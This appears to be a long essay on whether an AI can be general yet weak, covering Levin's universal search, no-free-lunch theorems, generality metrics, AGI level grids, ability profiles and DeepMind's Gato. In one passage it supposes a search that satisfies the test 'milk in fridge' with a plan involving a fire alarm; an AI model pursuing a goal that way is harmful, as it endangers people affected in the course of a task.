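Universal search looks through possible programs, rather than possible answers, for one that produces the answer. Programs are strings of bits, so a computer can list them all, starting with the shortest. Some never finish, so the computer can't run each one to completion before starting the next. Levin's solution was to give every program a share of the time, with shorter programs getting more.

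Schaul and Schmidhuber describe the procedure in *Towards Practical Universal Search*. In phase 1, the computer runs every one-bit program for one step. In phase 2, one-bit programs get two steps and two-bit programs get one. In phase 3, one-bit programs get four steps, two-bit programs get two and three-bit programs get one. A program of l bits gets 2^(k−l) steps in phase k. After each run, the computer checks the output and stops if the problem is solved. If no program has solved it by the end of a phase, the next phase doubles the time for every program and adds programs that are one bit longer.

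If a program of l bits would solve the problem in t steps, it gets enough time when 2^(k−l) reaches t, at about phase l + log₂ t. Levin's procedure uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. This limits the number of short programs, so phase k takes at most about 2^k steps. The earlier phases together add less than about another 2^k. The total is therefore 2^l × t steps, to within a small factor.

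On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, with a solution that itself needs only 1,000 steps, the search would take roughly this long:

| Length of the program | Time to find it |
|---|---|
| 30 bits | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 36 years |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years |

Forty bits is only enough to store the word "print" in ordinary computer text. Faster hardware hardly helps, because each extra bit doubles the work. A computer a million times faster could find programs only about 20 bits longer in the same time, which is two or three more letters. These figures come from counting programs, so they don't depend on any unproved assumption about how hard the problems are.

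In theory, though, universal search is very good. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, describes it as at most a constant factor slower than any other fixed algorithm. The factor is about 2^l, where l is the length of the best program in bits, and it stays the same however large the problem gets. If the best route-planning program is 60 bits long, universal search will be about 2^60 times slower than that program, whether the map has ten towns or ten million. Theorists who study how running time grows can ignore this factor, but it makes universal search far too slow for anyone who needs a route.

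All the ways to make these procedures faster add knowledge. Schaul and Schmidhuber changed the programming language so that useful instructions for a particular field had short codes. They tried this on 100 logic puzzles, half of which had no solution. One existing solver was fast but never stopped on a puzzle without a solution, and another was slower but could handle both kinds. Their search divided its time between the two and never took more than three times as long as the better one. It was fast because it no longer searched all programs. Schaul and Schmidhuber call the conflict between generality and speed unresolvable: "the more general the language, the bigger the slowdown factor".

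Schmidhuber's version of the search builds up its own knowledge by solving one task after another and reusing programs that worked on earlier tasks. It learned a general solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, which other learning programs had repeatedly failed to do. This seems a more promising way to combine breadth with power, since nobody has to know in advance which fields the system will need to know about. The method depends on later tasks having something in common with earlier ones.

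### Does speed belong to intelligence?

Universal search is a candidate for an AI that is general and dumb. It meets even the strictest of the three readings of "without specified methods", because it has had no training. The user must supply a test of success, but that isn't a method, since a person can recognise an open safe without knowing how to open it.

This procedure is weak in practice, because nobody can wait 36,500 years. In two weeks, it can solve checkable problems of any kind, but only if a very short, quick program can solve them, which is almost exactly what "broad but weak" means. It would also be unwise. Given a perfect simulation of the neighbourhood and the test "milk in fridge", it would return the first plan that passed, even if that plan involved a fire alarm. Without a simulation, it couldn't run errands at all, because an assistant can't try out a trillion plans in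 a real street.

Newell and Simon (1976) give a good reason to doubt that this is intelligence of any kind. In their view, a system that generates possible solutions one after another with limited resources shows intelligence to the extent that it arranges for real solutions to turn up early. For such a system, intelligence "consists in making wise choices of what to do next". Universal search does make one choice of this kind, since it prefers short programs. But it learns nothing from its failures, and if someone gives it the same problem again, it starts from the beginning.

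This objection is more about waste than speed. A brilliant engineer who thought a thousand times more slowly than other people would be a poor choice for urgent work, but she would still consider only sensible designs, whereas universal search would consider mostly nonsense even on a very fast computer. So it seems right to count avoiding wasteful search as part of intelligence, and to treat hardware speed separately.

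Not every definition of intelligence requires efficient use of computing power. AIXI, the top scorer under Legg and Hutter's definition, needs an unlimited amount. Chollet's and Wang's definitions would rate universal search very low or exclude it, since it doesn't learn. Whichever definition is used, universal search shows that a system can be both extremely broad and extremely weak, and anyone who can program could write one in an afternoon. It is harder to say whether a broad, weak system can also be useful.

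### No free lunch

Universal search assumes that short programs are worth trying first. Every method that beats blind guessing makes some assumption like this, and the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997, explain why. In their set-up, a problem f assigns a score to every possible answer, and a method a tries m different answers and records the scores, d. For any two methods,

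Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible problem f. In words, if we add up the results over all possible problems and count each problem equally, every method does as well as every other. A method that does better than blind guessing on some problems must do worse on others.

In a version for learning, an assistant has seen a shop open on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and has to predict Thursday. There are 16 possible patterns for the four days. Only two fit what the assistant has seen, one with the shop open on Thursday and one with it closed. If all patterns count equally, predicting "open" is right half the time, the same as predicting "closed" or tossing a coin.

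In real towns, a shop that has opened three days running will probably open on the fourth, so nobody would predict by tossing a coin. The theorems are consistent with this because they assume that every pattern is equally likely. Almost all long patterns look like coin tosses, so nobody could learn anything in a world where that assumption held. Legg and Hutter avoid the result by giving simple environments more weight.

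The theorems therefore leave open the possibility of a method that works on nearly every problem people or machines are likely to meet, even though no method can do better than guessing on average whatever the world is like. Most people want that kind of breadth from general intelligence.

### The case against generality

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems in a broader argument that nobody can build a truly general AI. They compare two systems with the same finite amount of energy. The one that learns a limited set of tasks should outperform the one that spreads its energy over infinitely many, because the second system's energy for each task falls towards zero. They conclude that AGI can't exist if it is defined as covering everything a computer could do.

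Goldfeder and colleagues support this with examples from several fields. In biology, a generalist organism has traits suited to various environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. In machine learning, "negative transfer" occurs when training a model on one task makes it worse at another because both need the same limited capacity. AlphaFold made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because it was built for that purpose, and Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also folded laundry would predict them as well. They add that planning problems can be intractable in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect that a system could plan with little computation in an arbitrary environment.

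The energy argument depends on tasks having nothing in common. If each task needs separate preparation, dividing a budget equally between n tasks leaves each with 1/n of it. But someone who learns to read can handle leases, recipes and bus timetables without learning to read again for each. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share structure, so the disagreement is about how much structure real tasks share.

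A system also doesn't have to prepare for every task in advance. Universal search is a program of a dozen lines that applies to infinitely many problems, and it uses energy only on the one it is working on. Finite resources severely limit how well it does, but they don't reduce the range of problems it can attempt. Read this way, the argument gives a reason to expect a completely general AI to be weak, but doesn't show that one is impossible.

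Some of their examples also concern how a system works inside more than what it can do. They point out that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the model, and take this as an admission that specialisation works better. It may well be one, but a single machine that could read a household's lease and plan its meals would still be general, however it worked inside.

*The Relativity of AGI* is more formal and reaches a less drastic conclusion. It treats "general" as a relation between a system and a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a limit on resources. For breadth, it requires the system to do well enough on a large enough share of the tasks that come up.

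Whether a system counts as general depends on the mix of tasks, and the proof is short. Suppose a system does better at one task than another, and the pass mark is set between its two results. The system passes if only the first task ever comes up and fails if only the second does. The same paper shows that a system's score under the least favourable mix is its score on its worst task, so a system that counted as general under every possible mix would have to be good at every task.

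*The Relativity of AGI* also argues that generality is fragile. Suppose an assistant must succeed at 95% of errands to count as general, and it succeeds at 97%. Replacing just over 2% of its errands with ones it can't do would disqualify it. The paper calls such changes "arbitrarily small", but this overstates what it proves. Its proof uses a change larger than the allowed failure rate, which is 5% in this example. A small change can disqualify a system only if it is already close to the pass mark.

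Nobody should call an AI general without some idea of which tasks they mean and how much time and money it may use. The same applies to calling an AI weak, because how weak universal search looks depends on whether it has two weeks or 36,500 years. But a word can depend on a comparison and still be informative. Whether a child is tall depends on which children we compare them with, yet doctors still find that comparison useful.

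*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a blog post of October 2025, also concedes that no rule of thumb is good for everything, and that general intelligence may be a mirage as a scientific goal. But it compares AGI to a word processor. Word processing isn't one natural ability, and people still pay writers, yet everybody knows roughly what a word processor is and how much it changed office work. A machine could likewise cover enough of the tasks that people now do by thinking without covering them all.

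### Imperfect generality

The account of general intelligence that compares humans with chimpanzees includes a more direct reply to these arguments, which begins with the concession that perfect generality is impossible. If a safe has a random combination a thousand digits long, a scrap of paper with the combination written on it will open the safe, but no mind, however intelligent, could open it by thinking.

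Some minds are more general than others. A theory that describes humans and chimpanzees as narrow in the same way leaves out the difference it was meant to explain.

The reply also gives a reason to expect tasks to share more than they seem to. Captaining a ship and forging a sword both require someone to correct their movements as they go and to build long sequences of actions out of shorter ones, though an ancient Greek would have thought the skills unrelated. If they had nothing in common, it would be strange that humans are better than other apes at both. This isn't a detailed theory of the brain, and some tasks do turn out to have specialised solutions. Playing Go well, for example, turned out not to require general intelligence, though people once predicted it would. But the shared structure is a fair answer to an argument that depends on every new task being handled from scratch.

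Goldfeder and colleagues also admire the human ability to adapt, so they could accept nearly all of this and still object to the word "general". The remaining dispute is partly about that word and partly about the engineering question of whether one broad system or a collection of specialists will do more with the same resources. Neither side has shown that a broad system must be strong or must be weak.

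### All or nothing

People who hold that general intelligence is all or nothing compare it to Turing-completeness, a property of computers. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Without this property, there are some computations a system can't do no matter how much time it has. The requirement is easy to meet, since even a computer with only one type of instruction can be Turing-complete.

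On this view, general intelligence is the ability to build a mental model of anything that follows rules, from chess to chemistry, and to use any such model to plan towards any goal. Humans can do both. Someone who hears the rules of a new game can work out a decent strategy before playing it, whereas an animal supposedly learns about a new fruit by tasting it. Some things may be too complicated for a human to hold in mind, but pen and paper help, and on this view these are only limits of quantity.

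On this view, weak general systems can exist, but they are strong systems that lack resources. The part that does the general thinking may have little computing power, or the rest of the mind may seldom use it and often override it with habits. Early humans are the main example. They lived by hunting and gathering for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size, and then built cities with much the same brains. If this is right, the broad but weak assistant is temporary. It will soon stop being weak if its general part gets more computing power or more control over what the assistant does.

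Such a system would also be hard to recognise, since habits would still produce most of its behaviour. One proposed test is to train an AI only on what people knew up to a certain date and see whether it can make later discoveries. But if those discoveries came soon after the cutoff, the AI might make them by combining existing ideas. If they came much later, most humans would fail the test, although they are supposed to be generally intelligent. There may be a suitable gap between these extremes, but it isn't clear how to find it.

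Critics have replied that ordinary computers became Turing-complete decades ago and that programmers have since combined them with planning in many ways, without gains to match. Universal search illustrates the point clearly. It considers every possible program, so no model or plan is beyond its reach, yet a million times more computing power only lets it find programs about 20 bits longer. It would be strong with unlimited resources, but nobody could ever supply enough. A defender of the all-or-nothing view can answer that universal search isn't generally intelligent in the required sense, because it doesn't build concepts and reason with them. That seems fair, but then a system's strength depends on how well it builds and uses concepts, which looks very much like a matter of degree.

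Others accept that there is a threshold but doubt that crossing it has dramatic effects. Some programming languages are Turing-complete but too awkward for practical use. Humans may also be just past the threshold, since it takes decades of schooling to train a physicist. A general AI could be similarly awkward for a long time, and more computing power alone might not fix that.

A threshold can also be the end of a smooth trend. One commentator gave the example of the sum 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1. As r rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9, the sum goes from 2 to 5 to 10, and at r = 1 it has no limit. The difference between 0.9 and 1 is real, but the sum's growth makes it foreseeable. If general intelligence resembles this, we should expect increasingly capable systems before the threshold, some of them broad enough to be useful but still fairly weak.

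Defenders of the view also cite humans' apparent ability to understand everything they come across. They argue that if minds were only collections of special abilities, we would expect to see animals such as octopuses succeed by means we could never make sense of, and we don't. But this shows at most that humans understand more than octopuses do. It doesn't rule out degrees of understanding in between, and dogs do seem to understand more than goldfish.

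## Measuring breadth apart from strength

If dogs understand more than goldfish and people more than dogs, it should be possible to measure how general a mind is. To identify a broad but weak system, the measurement has to separate breadth from strength, and ordinary intelligence tests don't. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and he attributed this to a common factor he called *g*. But *g* describes how scores vary across a group. Someone with a high score may still fail every problem of one kind, and the score won't show it. Test designers also drop the questions everyone can answer, including those a broad but weak system would get right, because they don't distinguish one person from another.

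In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) ask "can we conceive a general system that is not very intelligent". Their example is an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing more. They replace general intelligence with two numbers, one for capability and one for generality, so that a system can score high on one and low on the other.

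### Success against difficulty

An average score can't separate breadth from strength. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagine two agents that attempt six tasks of unequal difficulty and both earn 62.5% of the marks. If difficulty is ignored, the first agent looks more general because it earns some marks on every task, while the second fails two completely. Sorting the questions by difficulty shows that the second agent is reliable on easy questions and bad at hard ones, while the first missed every question on one subject, including the easiest.

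Their definition therefore starts from difficulty. A fully general agent solves all tasks up to some level, however low that level is. Suppose a tester gives every task a difficulty h, and ψ(h) is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the agent solves. Plotting ψ against h gives a curve, which usually falls as the tasks get harder. The rest follows from the curve:

Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

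First moment: M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality: 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve. The first moment grows when the same amount of success falls on harder tasks. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty c and nothing beyond has a capability of c and a first moment of c²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If it swapped some easy successes for hard ones, its capability would stay the same, but its spread would rise.

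On a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10, three simple agents would score as follows:

| Agent | Capability | First moment | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 3, nothing above | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves 60% of tasks at every difficulty | 6 | 30 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| Solves only the tasks from 7 to 10 | 3 | 25.5 | 6.5 | 0.15 |

The 60% agent is twice as capable as the one that stops at 3, but far less general. It can do some tasks at every level, but it fails four in ten of the trivial ones. A household that knew how hard an errand was would know whether the weaker agent could do it, but could never be sure about the 60% agent. If two agents are both fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can. The 60% agent, though more capable, may well fail an errand that the weaker agent completes.

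The formulas don't show why the 60% agent fails. It might always succeed at six kinds of errand in ten and never at the other four, or it might have a 60% chance of success at each errand. The first agent, a specialist, seems narrow, while the second is just unreliable. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an early set of notes on the measure, counted a task as solved only if the agent's expected result passed a threshold, such as being right 70% of the time. Under that rule, the specialist keeps its capability of 6 and the unreliable agent drops to 0. The later version uses average success, so it gives both agents the same scores.

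The notes also show that strength can grow without any loss of breadth, so the mathematics doesn't force a trade-off between them. One agent has a steep curve that drops at a difficulty of about 10.5, and another has the same curve moved four units to the right. The second agent's capability is 14.51, compared with 10.50 for the first, and both have a spread of 0.25.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think that limited resources favour breadth at a low level. Suppose an animal meets three situations equally often, two easy and one hard, and all bring the same reward. A species that can cope with the two easy ones will probably do better than one that can cope only with the hard one. This is a good reason to expect broad but weak minds in nature. It applies less well to products, because their rewards are rarely equal. A company might earn much more from a program that designs one good drug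 than from one that can book haircuts and water plants.

### What the tests found

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescale generality to run from −1 to +1 so that it can be compared between tests. The three agents in the table would get +1, 0 and −1. The researchers then ask whether more capable agents tend to be more or less general. If the correlation were near 0, knowing an agent's capability would barely help us predict its generality.

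In one test, 496 people tried 23 mazes, looking for routes that collected as many yellow dots as possible. The researchers set the difficulty of each maze from features such as its size and the number of steps. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03. Average generality was 0.31, but about 13% of people scored below 0 because they did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. They may have used tricks that work only on some mazes, such as keeping to the middle. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in results, so there was little sign of *g*, even though some individuals were very general.

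In another test, 48 people tried to continue a series of letters or fill a gap in one. The difficulty of a series was the smallest value, over all programs that produce it, of the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Levin invented this measure, which is roughly the phase at which his universal search would find the answer. Generality averaged 0.45 and had a correlation of 0.36 with capability, so the better solvers tended to be somewhat more general.

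Twelve computer programs also took the letter test. Two of them looked for regular steps through the alphabet and did very well, but most people were more general than they were, because these programs solved some hard series of that type and missed simple series of other types. A third, MagicHaskeller, wasn't designed for letter series and scored near the middle of the human range on both measures. On a separate set of 140 exercises in learning from rewards, however, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

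For object recognition, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.92. People, macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People scored highest on both measures. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this correlation. The pictures covered a narrow range of difficulty and the results were averages for whole groups, so the design may have produced the correlation. The correlation is also based on only eight points, one for each group.

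The last example involves 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by petal and sepal size. One measure of difficulty counted a flower as difficult if its nearest neighbours in the data belonged to other species. The test using this measure was the only one in which more capable programs tended to be noticeably less general. A neural network was the most capable program, and a type of decision tree was the most general. When difficulty was measured by how many questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, two other programs ranked first, one in capability and the other in generality.

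These results suggest that capability and generality can vary separately, most clearly in the mazes, where weak solvers were as likely to be general as strong ones. But each test covers a single type of puzzle. Someone who is fully general at mazes can solve every maze up to a certain difficulty, but that doesn't tell us whether they can read a lease. Showing that the two measures behave differently is a more modest result than finding a mind that is broad in the everyday sense and weak throughout.

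### What a perfect score can hide

An agent that solves only tasks below a difficulty of 0.1 has a spread of zero, just like one that solves everything up to 9. On a strict reading of the formula, a brick is fully general, since its capability and its first moment are both zero. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues intend people to read generality together with capability, and a capability of zero means the brick solves nothing. But "generality" here only means having no gaps below one's own limit. An agent with a very low limit may do few kinds of task, because not every kind has trivial versions, as arithmetic does. Kidney transplants, for example, probably have none.

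The score also depends on which tasks the tester includes. Suppose the 60% agent is an assistant that fails every errand involving paperwork, and paperwork makes up 40% of the test. If the tester drops those errands, the assistant solves everything up to 10. Its spread falls from 4.9 to 0, although its abilities haven't changed.

The choice of difficulty scale causes a similar problem. Suppose one assistant completes every errand needing up to two decisions, half of those needing between two and four, and none beyond that. Another completes every errand needing up to seven decisions, half of those needing between seven and nine, and none beyond that. Both have a spread of 1. If the tester instead measures difficulty by the number of possible plans, with two options at each decision, h decisions make 2^h plans. The range in which the assistants succeed half the time becomes 4 to 16 plans for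 the weaker one and 128 to 512 for the stronger. Their spreads become 6 and 192, so the weaker assistant now counts as far more general, even though both scales put the errands in the same order.

Hernández-Orallo admitted in 2018 that changing the scale of difficulty, for example to a logarithmic one, changes the measured capability, and suggested that the best scales have units that can sensibly be added. Such units are available when difficulty is a number of steps or of things to remember. It is less clear how to put folding laundry and reading a lease on one scale. Testers can also count a task as difficult if most people fail it, but the result then depends on who those people are. Because of Moravec's paradox, many machines would also fail tasks that this scale rates as easy while passing ones it rates as hard.

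The order of the tasks, from easiest to hardest, matters most. If a tester ranked tasks by whether one agent could do them, that agent would always score as fully general, since every task it could do would count as easy. The order therefore has to come from something other than that agent's results, and a poor theory of difficulty can make the scores misleading. In one experiment, ten rats had to tell new smells from up to 72 that they had met before. Researchers expected each rat to succeed until its memory was full and then fail, but performance hardly depended on the number of smells, and most rats scored close to 0 for generality. Those scores probably reflect a problem with the theory of rat memory more than the breadth of the rats' abilities.

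Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose evaluating AI models by their generality instead of their intelligence. They point out that people don't always prefer to use the models that score higher on the ARC puzzles, and they argue that testers can measure breadth without assuming that a hidden quality called intelligence explains it. This seems reasonable, since a customer can count the kinds of task an assistant can do without having a theory of its mind.

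Their formula is less convincing. It defines spread as the scatter of an agent's successes around their average difficulty, which differs from the 2021 definition they cite. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 3 has a spread of 1.5, and so does an agent that solves only the tasks from 7 to 10. A measure of generality should distinguish between these two agents. An agent that solves everything up to 9 has a spread of 7.8, so it looks less general than the one that stops at 3 because it can do more.

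### Levels and grades

People who write policy usually want something simpler than a curve. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) uses a grid that rates performance and breadth separately. Each level of performance has a narrow cell, for systems limited to a clearly defined set of tasks, and a general cell, for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

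| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue and AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold |

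The general cell of the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", is for systems that are broad but weak. This gives the grid an advantage over definitions under which a system must have human-level strength to count as general. In 2023 the grid had ChatGPT in that cell and nothing in the general cells of the four higher levels. A system's level depends on how well it does at *most* tasks, so it can be brilliant at a few and still count only as "Emerging".

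The grid has five levels of strength but treats breadth as yes or no. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades breadth too, on a five-level scale of generality. It grades an agent separately on autonomy (how much it does without supervision), efficacy (how much it can change in the world) and goal complexity.

Goal complexity is the closest of these to strength. At the lowest active grade, an agent pursues one goal fairly directly, such as turning off a light. Higher grades require it to break a goal into parts, put them in order and balance them against each other. Conditions also make a goal more complex, so getting milk without upsetting the neighbours is a more complex goal than just getting milk. A fault that looks like bad judgement may therefore partly be a lack of strength. The top grade also includes interpreting vague instructions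 and forming new goals, which many people would consider a different kind of ability from managing a long plan.

Separate grades suit regulators better than a single label. An assistant that runs easy errands of every kind would get a high grade for generality and a low one for goal complexity, and its efficacy would depend on what its owner connected it to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have very different profiles with different tools. They also give equal efficacy grades to an agent with limited powers over physical objects and one with greater powers that must act through people. A weak system may therefore need closer supervision than a strong one if it can operate machinery.

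### Profiles of abilities

A tester can also look for gaps between subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues do this with their ten abilities, each worth 10% of an overall "AGI score". Full marks in all ten would mean matching a well-educated adult. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
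| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, from 2023 and 2025, so the scores don't describe the much stronger models of late 2026.

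The zeros for storing memories come from tests of whether a model can recall something the user mentioned earlier, such as a grocery list or the plot of a film. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around such gaps by giving a model a huge amount of text to read at once in place of a lasting memory, or by letting it search the internet because it can't reliably recall facts. These "contortions" can create an illusion of breadth, and they tend to break down on work that lasts for weeks. But it isn't obvious that they should count against a system, because people also write shopping lists to make up for unreliable memory, and we don't consider them less generally intelligent for it.

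A total score can hide a missing ability. A system that scores 90% in nine abilities and 0% in the tenth averages 81%, which sounds close to human. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about a similar case, a system with a total of 90% that can't store memories, and recommend publishing the score for each ability. Aguilera Briones adds that their definition doesn't say whether performing on request is enough. An assistant that plans and remembers only when asked might pass every test and still be of little practical use.

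Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores and changes how to combine them. The formula is a generalised mean:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Low scores pull the result down more as p falls. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. A single zero makes that product zero, so the system with nine scores of 90% and one of 0% drops from 81% to 0. A system with 30% in everything gets 30% either way. Comparing the two results helps distinguish these systems, since both could arguably be called "general but weak" but only the second is evenly weak.

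Fourati avoids choosing one value of p by averaging the results for all values between −1 and 1. GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average, a point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues' total, but 24% on Fourati's measure. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. Fourati argues that this measure is fairer because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting memory, so a serious weakness in one ability should limit the rest.

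The exact figures deserve little trust. GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. By the same rule, the system with nine scores of 90% would get about 23%. A replacement a million times smaller would cut GPT-5's 16% to about 4%. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because the tests measure different things and an easier test would have matched the ordinary average.

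A deeper problem with penalising unevenness so heavily is that the formula treats all ten abilities alike, when whether a gap matters depends on what the ability is for. A profoundly deaf adult could score 0 for hearing, which would make the geometric mean 0 too, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. Losing the ability to form memories seems much worse, because it interferes with almost everything else. Dividing the abilities more finely also creates more zeros, and with a fine enough division probably everyone would score zero. GPT-5 gets 70% for reasoning, but Fourati finds that taking the geometric mean of the five skills that make up reasoning lowers this to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights.

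### Strange intelligence

These choices about weights, scales and averages support an objection from the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as using information to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments. There are enormously many goals and environments, and no natural way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give it a very different score. GPT-5's scores of 58% and 24%, for example, come from the same ten test results.

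Using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would fail at nearly all their goals in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a dolphin would be unfair to call us stupid for coping badly in its environment, and that we can be unfair to machines in the same way. They call human patterns of strength and weakness "familiar intelligence", and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman skill with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

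One of their examples concerns programs that recognise objects in pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program mistakes the object for something absurd. Critics have concluded that such programs understand nothing, but later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. Humans fall for optical illusions, and we don't take this as proof that they lack general intelligence. On this view, we shouldn't conclude that a system is dumb from one ridiculous error, or that it is broadly capable from one excellent result, such as a high IQ score.

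This warning is useful but limited. A strange mistake can still make a task fail. An assistant that sometimes puts the milk in the oven is a problem for its owner, even if it is superb at other things. The objection also applies only to a single error or a small range of errors. Failures across many unrelated easy tasks would be good evidence of weakness, at least on those tasks.

The objection applies more to precise rankings than to comparisons in general. Suppose one system scores 90% and 20% on two kinds of task, and another scores 40% and 60%. If both kinds count equally, the first system averages 55% and the second 50%, but the second system scores higher if the second kind of task counts three times as much. No fact about the systems settles which weights are right. But a system that did better on both kinds would score higher under any weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves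 accept that generality comes in degrees, and that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

The objection mostly fails against the clearest case of a broad but weak system, an agent that solves every task up to a difficulty of 3 and nothing harder. Its spread is zero whatever weights the tester gives to different kinds of task, because its limit is the same for every kind. Stretching the difficulty scale changes its measured capability but not its spread. Only a different order of difficulty could raise the spread above zero, and strange intelligence makes that a serious possibility. If the tasks that are easy for people are scattered among the ones that are hard for a machine, the same machine could look evenly weak on one reasonable order and highly capable with puzzling gaps on another.

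## Whether AI systems have been broad but weak

The first AI that looked broad but weak was probably Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022. Its single neural network played Atari games, captioned photographs, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). It could attempt all of them, but it often did worse than a program built for a single task.

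### One network, 604 tasks

Gato works like a language model that predicts actions as well as words. Reed and colleagues cut its training data into fragments of text, small squares of pictures, presses of a game controller and movements of a robot's joints, then strung these pieces together in one long sequence. The network learned to predict the next piece whenever that piece was text or an action. When Gato plays a game, it presses the button it predicts.

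Gato's examples for the games and simulated robots came from specialist programs that had already learned these tasks by trial and error. Reed and colleagues found that it helped to keep only attempts that reached at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score, so Gato learned mostly from successes. They usually indicated which task they wanted by first giving Gato a recording of a successful attempt.

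"A Generalist Agent" scores Gato on 604 tasks, on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the specialist's performance. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of them. It did at least as well as the average person at 23 Atari games, but its conversation was often superficial or wrong. The tasks were somewhat less varied than one might expect from their number, since 254 came from one collection of 3D navigation games.

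Training on many kinds of tasks seems to have made Gato somewhat weaker. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, it beat the average person at 44 games. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger version to do better.

Critics questioned what Gato added, since its builders had first needed specialist programs to produce training examples. They argued that a folder of those programs would have been about as useful, and that giving Gato a recording was rather like picking a file from the folder. Defenders replied that examples could also come from people, or from programs that nobody can run any more. They also expected a single network to eventually get better at one task by training on another, which a folder of separate programs can't do.

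Reed and colleagues tested this on four tasks left out of Gato's training. Gato could take in only 1,024 pieces of data at a time, too few for a useful demonstration of a new task, so they had to train it further on examples of each task. To save computing power, they used a smaller version of Gato and compared it with networks whose earlier training was less varied or that had none.

The results were mixed. Training on everything worked best for swinging up a pole on a moving cart and for a robot assembly task, and training on similar tasks came second. Training on text and pictures alone didn't help with the pole and made the assembly task worse. In a game about collecting apples, training on similar games was enough. In a boxing game, a network with no earlier training did best.

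Gato did better in a test with a real robot. All of its stacking examples had shown a red block going onto a blue one. After further training that included 500 human demonstrations of putting blue on green, which took under three hours to record, it succeeded at the new task 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on that task succeeded 0.5% of the time. The earlier training helped a lot, but the old and new tasks were almost the same.

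### A collection of skills, or an ability that produces them

Suppose one household assistant knows 1,000 errands, but knowing one never helps it with another. A second assistant knows only 100, but it can manage an errand slightly different from those it knows, then use what it learned to manage one that differs more. The first assistant is broader today, but the second may become broader, and it is more like Beth with her map than Alice with her memorised routes.

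Some people doubt that generality is anything more than a long list of skills. If we take away mathematics, long projects, scientific research and everything else that companies want from an AGI, it isn't obvious that anything remains. Adaptability might remain, or the ability to carry lessons from one field to another, but the doubter can add these to the list because they are abilities too.

The doubter seems right that there is no extra ingredient beyond a system's abilities. But the ability to learn new kinds of errand is unusual because it lets the system gain more abilities. A household with the first assistant would be stuck as soon as it needed something nobody had foreseen.

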